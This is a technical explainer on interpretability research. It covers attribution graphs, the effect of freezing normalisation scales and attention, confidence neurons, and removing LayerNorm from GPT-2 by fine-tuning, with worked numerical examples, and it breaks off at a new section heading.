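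They tested the graph by changing latents in the original model, with its attention weights still frozen. They multiplied the activations of a whole supernode by −1, recalculated the later layers and compared the result with the graph. Suppressing the latents for a word weakened the latents for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA\_" supernode, as the graph predicts. But suppressing "say \_A" had only a minor effect on the output until they multiplied its activation by −5. They attribute this partly to the supernode's size, since it contains one latent and "say D\_" contains six, and partly to its indirect route to the output.

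These results support the graph only in broad outline. For each supernode, the group chose the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect on the output, which makes a positive result more likely. They also point out that an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because with attention frozen, the graph and the experiment measure nearly the same linear effect. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the real test is the effect on C.

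An addition problem gave a clearer test of separate paths. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one path in its graph finds the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18), but it would predict 92 in the second case (6 + 6 = 12). The graph correctly separated the paths, but it did not let the researchers predict the exact answers.

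A broader test on 20 prompts switched off every latent in each graph and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences in the graph was 0.72. Some of this agreement comes from direct edges, where the two were almost certain to match.

### What the graphs leave out

Sometimes the important steps are all in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled letters, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also show only active latents, which is a problem when the model's answer depends on keeping a latent off. In Haiku, for instance, latents for familiar names suppress latents for "can't answer". To find the suppressed latents, the researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people.

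In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, report that several groups had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B first activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin", but it also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues agree that error nodes often block the important paths. They describe the graphs as execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare many graphs.

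### Planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used attribution graphs in this way to study whether models plan without writing the plan down. They set two conditions for this kind of planning. First, the model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. Second, the same representation must cause the model to choose earlier words that fit. Reading the future word from the activations is not enough, because the model might not use that information.

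In the simplest test, five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, completed sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". All five usually produced "a" when it was correct, but only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always produced "a".

In a typical graph for the largest model, latents for accounting are already active at "is". They activate latents that promote the word "accountant", and these activate latents that promote "a" or "an". Only a small share of the total influence passes through the latents for the planned word, presumably because much of the rest comes from recognising that the sentence needs an article at all.

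Hanna and Ameisen identified planning latents automatically by checking which active latents promoted the planned word or responded mainly to texts containing it. When a model had correctly chosen "an", switching these latents off made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Doing the same to random latents did not help. For sentences that required "a", neither change made much difference, perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

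The researchers also tested whether the effect passes through the intermediate latents in the graph, since the latents for "accountant" might instead write in a direction that promotes "an" directly. They repeated the changes while holding all other latents fixed, and the effects were much weaker. This is good evidence for the longer path, which the graph alone does not confirm. A sceptic might still say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single phrase, with no planning. The researchers reply that the models show similar planning when choosing between "there is" and "there are" before a number, where this explanation is less plausible.

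The models planned much less when writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. The graphs showed latents for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, which the model retrieved near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these latents and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy for ordinary rhymes, so the latents helped determine the final word.

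To find out whether they also shaped the words before it, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, then had the model finish both kinds of line while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases, which suggests that the model had not chosen the earlier words to lead up to it. Anthropic researchers had previously found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did choose a rhyme, "rabbit", in advance and write a line that led up to it. In the Qwen-3 models, such preparation was rare and mostly limited to short phrases such as "in the night".

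## Why does normalisation tie every part to every other?

Attribution graphs freeze the normalisation scale, but in the model itself the scale depends on everything in the residual stream at that token. An earlier latent can therefore change a later latent's input even if the later latent doesn't read it.

### An example with two parts

Suppose the stream at one token is $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, the sum of $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ from one earlier latent and $(0, 4, 0, 0)$ from another. A later latent reads only the first entry. The root mean square of the stream is $\sqrt{(9 + 16)/4} = 2.5$, so after RMSNorm (with all gains equal to 1) the later latent's input is $3/2.5 = 1.2$.

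Removing the second part changes the stream to $(3, 0, 0, 0)$. Its root mean square falls to 1.5, so the later latent's input rises from 1.2 to $3/1.5 = 2$. If the latent has a threshold of 1.5, it switches on, even though the entry it reads is still 3. Freezing the scale at 2.5 would keep the input at 1.2 and miss this increase of 0.8.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the stream the removed part accounts for. If the part is perpendicular to everything else and makes up a share $s$ of the stream's squared length, removing it multiplies all the other readings by

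$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - s}} .$$

In the example, $s$ is 16/25 and the factor is 1.67. If the stream consists of $k$ equally long perpendicular parts, $s$ is $1/k$ and removing one part raises the other readings by about $1/(2k)$, which is 0.5% when $k$ is 100. A part with 99% of the squared length shrinks everything else to a tenth of the size it would have without that part.

Real parts are seldom exactly perpendicular. Removing a part that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream more than this formula predicts. Removing a part that points against the rest can lengthen the stream and so weaken all the other readings.

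### The derivative

For small changes, we can read the effect off the derivative of RMSNorm. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, give it in a general form. Without the gains and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a small change $h$ to the stream $x$ changes the normalised vector by

$$\frac{h}{R} - \frac{x\,(x \cdot h)}{d\,R^3},$$

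where $R$ is the root mean square of $x$ and $d$ is the number of entries. The first term is the change at a fixed scale, which is all that freezing keeps. The second comes from the change in the scale.

Suppose the change lies along the stream's direction, so that $h = \eta x$ for some small number $\eta$. Since $x \cdot x = dR^2$, the two terms both equal $\eta x / R$ and cancel. More generally, the second term removes the part of $h$ along $x$, leaving only the part that changes the stream's direction. This is another form of the earlier fact that doubling a vector doesn't change its RMSNorm output.

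For an earlier part $c$ and a later latent that reads along $r$, the derivative gives a connection of

$$\frac{1}{R}\left( r \cdot c \;-\; \frac{(r \cdot x)(x \cdot c)}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \right).$$

In a sparsely connected network, $r \cdot c$ would be zero for most pairs. The other term is zero only if the later latent currently gets nothing from the stream or the earlier part is perpendicular to the whole stream. Neither is likely to hold exactly, so normalisation adds an edge from practically every part to every later one. Baroni and colleagues give this as one reason normalisation makes interactions hard to analyse. The edge starts at a single token, but attention can carry its effects to others.

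### What happens to a search for sparse connections

A method that counts any effect as a connection will find a dense network no matter how good the dictionaries are. A thousand earlier parts and a thousand later latents have up to a million connections through the normalisation scale alone.

Weak edges can add up, so ignoring them may not solve the problem. In the earlier example of 100 equal parts, removing one raises the others by 0.5%, but removing 50 raises the rest by 41%, well above the 25% from adding up fifty separate effects. Researchers do something similar whenever they switch off everything outside a small circuit to test whether it works alone. Replacing the other parts with average values instead of zeros should soften the effect, since the stream then keeps more of its length.

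The extra connections have a simple structure, because they all pass through one number, the scale. In the formula above, the second term multiplies $r \cdot x$, which depends on the later latent, by $x \cdot c$, which depends on the earlier part. We could replace a million edges with 2,000 by drawing a single node for the scale, with a thousand edges in and a thousand out. But this node would divide its targets' inputs instead of adding to them, so the contributions into a latent would no longer form a simple sum. Someone reading the graph would also have to work out why the stream was long or short on each prompt.

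*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) lists three main complaints about LayerNorm in interpretability. One is that it makes a transformer hard to split into separate paths. Another is that nobody knew whether LayerNorm did anything important in a trained model. It can, at least in toy models. Heimersheim cites a 2022 demonstration by Winsor in which LayerNorm was a network's only nonlinearity.

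### How far off are frozen estimates?

Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the normalisation scale for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They removed one head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation and recorded how much the correct next token's score (its logit) changed. Then they estimated the same change with the scale frozen. Across all heads and 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30 to 66%).

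This seems far too large for an effect that should be around half a percent. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula that explains it. Let $S$ be the scale before removing a head and $S'$ the scale after. If the head affects the output only directly, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}},$$

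where $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own contribution, measured at the old scale. The formula uses logits shifted so that their average over all tokens is zero, since a shift common to every token doesn't affect the predictions.

Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.4 to it. Removing the head shortens the stream slightly, so $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.4 = -0.21$, while the frozen estimate is −0.4. The 2% change in scale offsets about half of the head's effect because it applies to the whole logit, of which the head contributes only a small part. If the ratio were 1.05, removing this helpful head would slightly raise the correct token's logit.

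Rushing and Nanda found something like this when they studied *self-repair*, in which the rest of a model partly makes up for a removed component. In Pythia-160M, the attention and MLP blocks in a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads. They still found self-repair there, and zeroing one such head's output sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. For another head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation scale fell on all of these tokens when they zeroed the head's output, and on 91% when they replaced it with the head's output from an unrelated text.

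They suggest that heads' outputs tend to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, particularly when the heads strongly promote the correct token, so removing a head shortens the stream vector. They estimate that changes in scale account for possibly 30% of the self-repair of heads' direct effects. The amount varied widely from token to token, so one can't apply a fixed correction to frozen estimates.

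### When a few entries dominate

The residual stream sometimes contains *massive activations*, entries that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. They usually occur at particular tokens, often the first. As one direction comes to dominate the vector, the normalised vector approaches that direction at a fixed length, and everything else shrinks towards zero in the input to the next block.

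Su and colleagues studied massive activations in hybrid models, which mix ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper variant whose memory has a fixed size. In two models with about 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, they set the four largest entries of the first token's stream to zero before every ordinary attention layer. These four really did dominate: in the median case, the next four largest entries had only 7% of their combined length in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one. The group then compared two versions of the deletion. In one, the model recomputed the scale as usual. In the other, it kept the scale from just before each deletion. This is the average accuracy on four tasks that involve retrieving information from the prompt:

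| Model | No deletion | Deletion, ordinary scale | Deletion, frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

In the smaller model, the change in scale accounts for nearly half of the damage. It accounts for almost all of the damage on one task, extracting fields from web pages, where accuracy fell from 30% to 2% with the ordinary scale but by less than one percentage point with the scale frozen. In the larger model, the change in scale seems to have helped, and accuracy on the same task was 41% with the ordinary scale and 20% with the frozen one. Deleting the entries also does damage directly, since accuracy fell in both models even with the scale frozen. But the change in scale altered the result by 7 to 11 percentage points, and nobody could have predicted the direction from the frozen version. These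 sizes are approximate because the test had 512 questions per model.

Massive activations also occur outside hybrid models. Baroni and colleagues note that in ordinary GPT-2 models, the first token's vector is typically almost ten times as long as the others.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons appear to act mainly through the normalisation scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a group of neurons in the last MLP block, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, that had puzzled earlier researchers. These neurons have large output weights, which training discourages unless they are useful, yet they hardly affect the logits directly.

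Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, whose logits are the first and second entries of the normalised stream. Nothing uses the third and fourth entries.

1. Without the neuron, the stream is $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. Its root mean square is 1, the logits are 2 and 0, and the first token gets a probability of 88%.
2. The neuron adds $(0, 0, 4, 4)$. The root mean square rises to 3, the logits shrink to 0.67 and 0, and the first token's probability drops to 66%.

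The neuron has made the model less confident without changing which token is most likely. In a real model, it would shrink tens of thousands of logits by the same factor.

The mechanism requires directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 Small, where about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions. Training leaves them free, which is rather surprising given how many features a model presumably has to fit into the residual stream.

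The group measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through the scale by fixing the neuron at its average activation and recording the change in the model's loss, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the change with the scale frozen was only a small fraction of the change with it recomputed. The group found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

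In one case study, the neurons lowered the model's confidence when it was continuing a repeated passage. More generally, neurons that reduce confidence lowered the loss when the model's prediction was wrong and raised it when the prediction was right. Reducing confidence is useful because a model that is confidently wrong incurs a very large loss.

Freezing the scale hides this effect. In the two-token example, a graph with the scale frozen at 3 would reproduce the logits of 0.67 and 0 exactly. But it would show no edge from the neuron to either token, because neither logit then depends on the entries the neuron writes to. A transcoder latent that replaced the neuron would also have no influence on the output in the graph, so pruning would delete it. The graph would explain why the first token's logit is higher than the second's, but not why the gap is so small.

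Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last MLP block, where nothing but the final normalisation lies between a neuron and the output. Neurons in earlier blocks might use the scale in similar ways, but this would be harder to detect.

### Ways of dividing up the credit

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, freeze the scale to credit each part of the stream separately, as attribution graphs do. Other methods divide the credit differently. In the first example, the later latent had an input of 1.2. This is how much of that input each method would assign to the two parts, and what one has to assume to take the answer as the part's importance:

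| Method | Credit to (3, 0, 0, 0) | Credit to (0, 4, 0, 0) | Total | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the scale | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Changing a part leaves the scale alone |
| Remove one part and recompute | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | Parts matter one at a time |
| Multiply each part by the gradient | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0 | Small changes predict large ones |
| Normalise each part alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | The rest of the stream doesn't matter |
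| Average the gradient on the way from zero | 6.1 | −4.9 | 1.2 | Activations close to zero are informative |

Freezing makes the credits easy to interpret and makes them add up to the right total. With the plain gradient, they add up to zero, because scaling both parts up together doesn't change the output.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) wanted to work out what latents do from the weights, without running the model on any text, so they had no recorded scale to freeze. Instead, they normalised each latent's decoder vector as if it were the whole stream, then computed which output tokens it promotes and how it affects the queries and keys of the next layer's attention heads. This discards information about strength, so the parts of length 3 and 4 in the example both come out with length 2.

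Liu and Deng argue that the order of the latents matters more for their purposes than exact values. To test whether this normalisation changes the order, they compared attention scores with and without it for 128 heads in Gemma 2 9B. The average rank correlation at each layer was between 0.90 and 0.99 for queries and between 0.88 and 0.98 for keys. These correlations offer limited reassurance, because neither set of scores uses the scale that the model would apply on real text. If the decoder vectors have similar lengths, normalising each one alone scales them all by similar amounts and could hardly change the order of the latents.

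Some comparisons don't require a test, though. All latents active at the same token share one scale, so the scale doesn't affect their order there. It also doesn't affect the order of the output tokens that one latent promotes. Liu and Deng also removed latents that appeared to promote a coherent group of tokens. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, this changed the top token's logit more than removing a comparable latent did. The method is therefore a reasonable way to find out what a latent promotes, but we cannot use it to measure how much the latent matters on a given prompt.

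The last row of the table uses *integrated gradients*. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activation, then multiplies that average by the size of each part. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), by Bushnaq and colleagues, uses it to measure interactions between layers in a search for sparsely interacting directions. They chose it partly because the credits it assigns to the parts always add up to the total change in the output.

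Integrated gradients work badly when applied directly to RMSNorm, because the normalised vector is nearly constant along the line except in a tiny region next to zero, where the gradient is enormous. The result therefore depends on the constant that prevents division by zero. With a typical value of 0.00001, the two parts in the example get 6.1 and −4.9, and a smaller constant would push these numbers further apart. This is a good reason for a method based on integrated gradients to handle normalisation separately, as Baroni and colleagues note that the Local Interaction Basis does.

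### Is freezing good enough?

The main argument for freezing the scale is that it doesn't vary much. Heimersheim cites earlier measurements showing that the scale in GPT-2 is similar across inputs, except at the first token and the end-of-text token, where it tends to be much larger. If nothing else mattered, replacing the scale in each layer with its average would barely affect the model.

Heimersheim broke GPT-2 Small by fixing the scale at an average value in all layers at once. The loss stayed above 20 or became NaN (not a number), and further training did not repair it. Guessing at random among the model's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Attribution graphs freeze the scale less harshly, because they record the right value for every token and so leave the output unchanged. Still, the experiment shows that the modest variation in the scale matters.

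Heimersheim nevertheless thinks freezing probably hides nothing important, because a model can learn to work without normalisation if one removes it gradually. That is some evidence, but a retrained model may have lost something the original used. For example, Baroni and colleagues found that confidence neurons no longer had any effect in a GPT-2 Medium without normalisation.

A better argument for freezing is that other errors may matter more. Researchers had blamed normalisation for the poor accuracy of attribution patching, the gradient shortcut that Marks and colleagues used to find circuits among SAE latents. They suspected it because the gradient of a normalised vector vanishes along the stream's own direction. Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation on 480 prompts about two people, comparing GPT-2 Small with a copy that had no normalisation. The gradient estimates were no more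 accurate in the copy, so other nonlinear steps, presumably in attention and the MLPs, must have caused most of the error.

Freezing the scale can also make an experiment clearer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which contribute more when researchers remove the heads that normally do a job. With the scale frozen, the known backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so most of it was not just rescaling. The other heads' average growth fell from about zero to clearly negative. In the ordinary model, the change in scale had apparently been increasing all their contributions, as one would expect if removing a few heads strengthens everything else. Removing this effect made the backups easier to tell apart from the rest.

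Freezing the scale therefore shows exactly how a latent's input on one prompt adds up, and it ranks the contributions at one token correctly. But it is poor at predicting what would happen if we removed a part, especially a large part or many small ones together. To measure the error, researchers have to let the model recompute the scale when they intervene, because an experiment that keeps the scale frozen leaves out the same term as the graph.

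## Can normalisation be removed from a trained model?

The error from freezing would disappear if the model itself used a fixed scale. Heimersheim found a way to retrain GPT-2 Small so that it does, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replace each LayerNorm with

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, the average scale at that place in the network. Everything in this formula folds into the next block's weights, so the retrained network has no normalisation step left.

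### Why removal has to be gradual

Fixing every scale at once ruined GPT-2 Small, probably because normalisation stops errors in size from spreading. Suppose a typical token's residual stream vector starts with length 1 and each of 12 blocks adds 1 in the same direction, so its final length is 13. A vector that starts at 2 ends at 14, because normalisation gives each block an input of the usual size. With the scales fixed at their typical values, each block instead receives an input twice the usual size. If its output grows in proportion, each block adds 2 and the vector ends at 26, twice the usual length. Attention scores grow more because each is the product of a query and a key. The score between two such tokens is four times too large. GPT-2's first token is an extreme case because its vector is unusually long.

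Heimersheim therefore fixed one scale at a time and fine-tuned the model in between, so that the weights could adapt. Heimersheim treated the normalisation before each attention block as two separate scales, one for the queries and keys (which determine where a head attends) and one for the values (which determine what it copies), because the values were more sensitive. The first token and the end-of-text token had their own, larger constant until near the end of the process. In a run that fixed most of the scales at once, the model never fully recovered.

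Baroni and colleagues followed the same order. For GPT-2 Small, they fine-tuned for 300 steps of about 520,000 tokens each:

1. From step 20, fix the scale before one MLP every two steps, from the first layer to the last.
2. From step 44, do the same for queries and keys.
3. From step 68, do the same for values, but every three steps.
4. At step 104, fix the final scale, before the unembedding.
5. Keep fine-tuning until step 300.

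Average scales drift during fine-tuning, so they kept updating each average until the moment they fixed it. They also added an auxiliary loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[(\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the scale at token $t$ just before the unembedding and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary tokens. The average leaves out the first token and end-of-text tokens, but the penalty applies to them too, so it pushes their scales towards everyone else's. An early version without this loss worked for GPT-2 Small but not for larger models.

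Even with it, some runs failed when gradients exploded, most often while the group was removing normalisation from the values. In some experiments they could fix all the MLP scales at once, or all the query and key scales, but they always had to leave gaps between fixing the value scales.

### The cost in accuracy

Fine-tuning changes a model even if nobody touches its normalisation. Baroni and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a control, with normalisation intact, for the same number of steps. They measured loss on OpenWebText, the collection used for fine-tuning, and on a filtered version of the Pile that leaves out sequences containing tokens never seen in OpenWebText:

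| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | No normalisation | Filtered Pile: original | Control | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without normalisation had a lower loss than the originals on OpenWebText, but only because they had extra training on it. Compared with the control, removing normalisation raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 on either dataset. For GPT-2 Large on the filtered Pile, nearly all of the increase over the original comes from fine-tuning itself. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control, so normalisation seems to give a small lasting benefit. Heimersheim estimated that a 0.05 increase in GPT-2 Small's loss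 is about the same as the increase from training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a worse problem on the unfiltered Pile, where its average loss was 130. Guessing at random gives 10.8. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, and Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three sequences out of 10,000. In each, the loss jumped at a formatting character in a combination missing from the fine-tuning text, such as a tab after a line break. It then stayed enormous for the rest of the sequence, reaching millions on some tokens. A final LayerNorm would have prevented this, because it fixes the length of the vector passed to the unembedding and so limits how large a logit can get.

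### Removing every scale together

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) explain in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* why the final normalisation is the riskiest to remove. If the correct token has a logit of 2 and its only rival has 0, the loss is 0.13. Without a final normalisation, doubling the final stream vector doubles both logits and lowers the loss to 0.02, so training can easily lower the loss by lengthening the vector whenever the model is already right. When the model is wrong, a longer vector raises the loss. If the rival has the logit of 2 and the correct token has 0, doubling the vector raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. A final normalisation removes the incentive to lengthen the vector, because the vector's length then has no effect on the logits.

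Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss does not prevent this growth, because it is zero whenever all tokens have the same scale, however large. Kanavalau and colleagues replace $\hat\sigma$ with a fixed target that they record before removal begins.

They also fade out all the normalisation steps together. Each one outputs a mixture,

$$g \cdot (\text{normalised vector}) + (1 - g) \cdot (\text{vector at a fixed scale}),$$

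and a single gate $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 throughout the network. Since this works, the order of removal can't be essential, though gradual change apparently is. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalisation had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, or 2.53 if they kept the final LayerNorm, against 2.47 for Baroni and colleagues' control. On OpenWebText it did slightly worse than Baroni and colleagues' version, 2.53 against 2.51.

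Removing every LayerNorm except the final one may be a sensible compromise for circuit research. Latents could then no longer affect one another through the normalisation scale, and only the step from the residual stream to the output tokens would still have a shared scaling factor.

### Which estimates improve

Without normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the final stream, so removing an attention head's output from that stream changes each logit by exactly the head's contribution. Baroni and colleagues had measured a 49% error with a frozen scale, and this fell to zero once normalisation was removed. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop, because the error in the fine-tuned control was 58%. The improvement applies only to what a head writes directly to the output, not to its effects on later blocks.

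Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses the same linearity to prove how much disturbance a prediction can withstand. Suppose one token's logit leads another's by $m$, and $v$ is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. If every entry of the final stream changes by at most $\epsilon$, the lead shrinks by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |v_i|$. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

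$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_i |v_i|} .$$

If the lead is 2 and the sum is 100, each entry can move by almost 0.02. If the model had a final LayerNorm, the calculation would also have to account for changes in the scale.

Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching, the gradient shortcut, more accurate. Averaged over layers, its errors were 0.026 larger in GPT-2 Small without normalisation than in the control, but this difference was small compared with its standard deviation across layers of 0.082. Baroni and colleagues swapped the whole residual stream at a token, a large change whose effect is hard to predict from any gradient. Swapping a single latent is a smaller change, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether removing normalisation would help there.

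### What else changes in the model

In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, like that of other tokens. This happened even in runs without the auxiliary loss. Many attention heads in language models put much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink, and researchers have linked it to that token's length. But removing normalisation only reduced the share of heads with at least 30% of their attention on the first token from 55% to 45%, so something other than length must keep most of these sinks in place.

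The confidence neurons stopped working without normalisation, although they still had large output weights and still wrote to directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. Holding the three strongest at their average values no longer changed the loss of GPT-2 Medium, whereas in the original model it had lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) by over 3%.

One would expect a model without these neurons to be overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose to 0.034. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gives the original model's error as 0.0019, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.020. That value lies outside its own interval, so it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error slightly less than doubled.

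These figures compare the modified model with the original, so they include whatever fine-tuning did. For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues also report the control:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| No normalisation | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The control was the most confident of the three, so removing normalisation from the largest model did not make its predictions more confident than fine-tuning alone did. Calibration still got slightly worse. Losing the confidence neurons accounts for only part of the harm from removal. When the group disabled the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without normalisation, but a gap of about 0.06 in the loss remained.

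### What the modified model says about the original

Baroni and colleagues concluded in their July 2025 abstract that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The loss of the confidence neurons shows that this goes too far. In a workshop version that September, they softened the claim to say that LayerNorm is not essential at inference for comparable language-modelling performance. The version that Baroni, Khara and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 fits the evidence. It was retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and its abstract makes the claim only for "these models", meaning GPT-2.

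An explanation found in a modified model may not hold for the original. Heimersheim did not know whether it would, but thought it might, because other interpretability tools had transferred between related models. Heimersheim's main aim was to understand some capable language model completely, and a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm would be enough for that. Someone who cares about the original can best use the modified model to generate hypotheses. They can find a circuit in the modified model, where the arithmetic is simple, then change the same parts in the original and see whether the output responds as predicted. This should work better for a circuit that looks up a fact than for one involving confidence or the first token, which removing LayerNorm is known to change.

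The method has also had limited testing on newer designs. In their conference slides, Baroni and colleagues still list it as an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Kanavalau and colleagues gradually removed RMSNorm while training small models with the gated MLPs used in recent language models. The largest had 30 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Removing all normalisation raised the loss by 0.8 to 1.8%. They warn that they did not test the extreme activations found in large modern models, which a fixed scale might handle badly.

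### Models that never had normalisation

Training without normalisation from the start would avoid the question of transfer. Noa Nabeshima did this in 2024 with TinyModel, a four-layer language model. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) leaves out RMSNorm in most of its experiments on one-layer transformers that learn arithmetic and counting. The post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* says that training larger models this way is very hard or impossible, though it bases this partly on hearsay.

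*Dynamic Tanh*, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains well in larger models. It replaces normalisation with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each entry of the stream separately, where $\alpha$ is learned. The tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so it limits large entries without measuring the size of the whole vector. In the earlier example, where two parts of the stream occupied different entries, removing one part would not change the value read from the other.

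However, most latents write to many entries at once, so their contributions interact again. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, one part is $(1, 1)$, another is $(1, -1)$, and a later latent adds up the two entries. The stream is $(2, 0)$, and the latent reads $\tanh(1) + \tanh(0) = 0.76$. Without the second part, the stream is $(1, 1)$ and the latent reads $2\tanh(0.5) = 0.92$. The second part is perpendicular to the direction the latent reads, so in a linear model removing it would not change the result. Baroni and colleagues likewise object that Dynamic Tanh is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands. Dynamic Tanh is useful for training but lacks the main advantage of a fixed scale, that contributions add.

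### Do circuits become sparser?

Removing normalisation deletes the edges that run through the scale, but many others may remain. Baroni and colleagues suggested, as future work, testing whether circuits of SAE latents, like those of Marks and colleagues, benefit from this removal.

Somani's experiments give some indirect evidence. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with a form of attention that sets many attention weights to exactly zero, then removed all 25 LayerNorms. This raised the loss by only 0.009, although the version with LayerNorm did not get the same extra training. Somani then searched the model for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs by deleting connections and checking whether the rest still gave the right answers. The two tasks were closing quotations with the right kind of quotation mark and closing brackets with the right kind of bracket.

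A quotation circuit with 17 connections made one mistake on 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit made none, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads in the model. Both tasks need nearly the same procedure, finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference must come from how this particular model learned them. Requiring perfect answers also makes the circuit larger, since an earlier bracket circuit missed only one prompt in 256.

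Somani did not run the same search on a model with LayerNorm, so we can't tell whether removing it made these circuits smaller. The parts were also whole heads and MLPs, which may be dense where latents would be sparse. The results do reveal another obstacle to small circuits, a second route to the same answer that removing normalisation left in place. The search for the quotation circuit picked out two attention heads, but with both switched off, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts.

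## What does freezing attention leave unexplained?

Attribution graphs freeze attention weights as well as the normalisation scale. A graph can therefore show what a head copied from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

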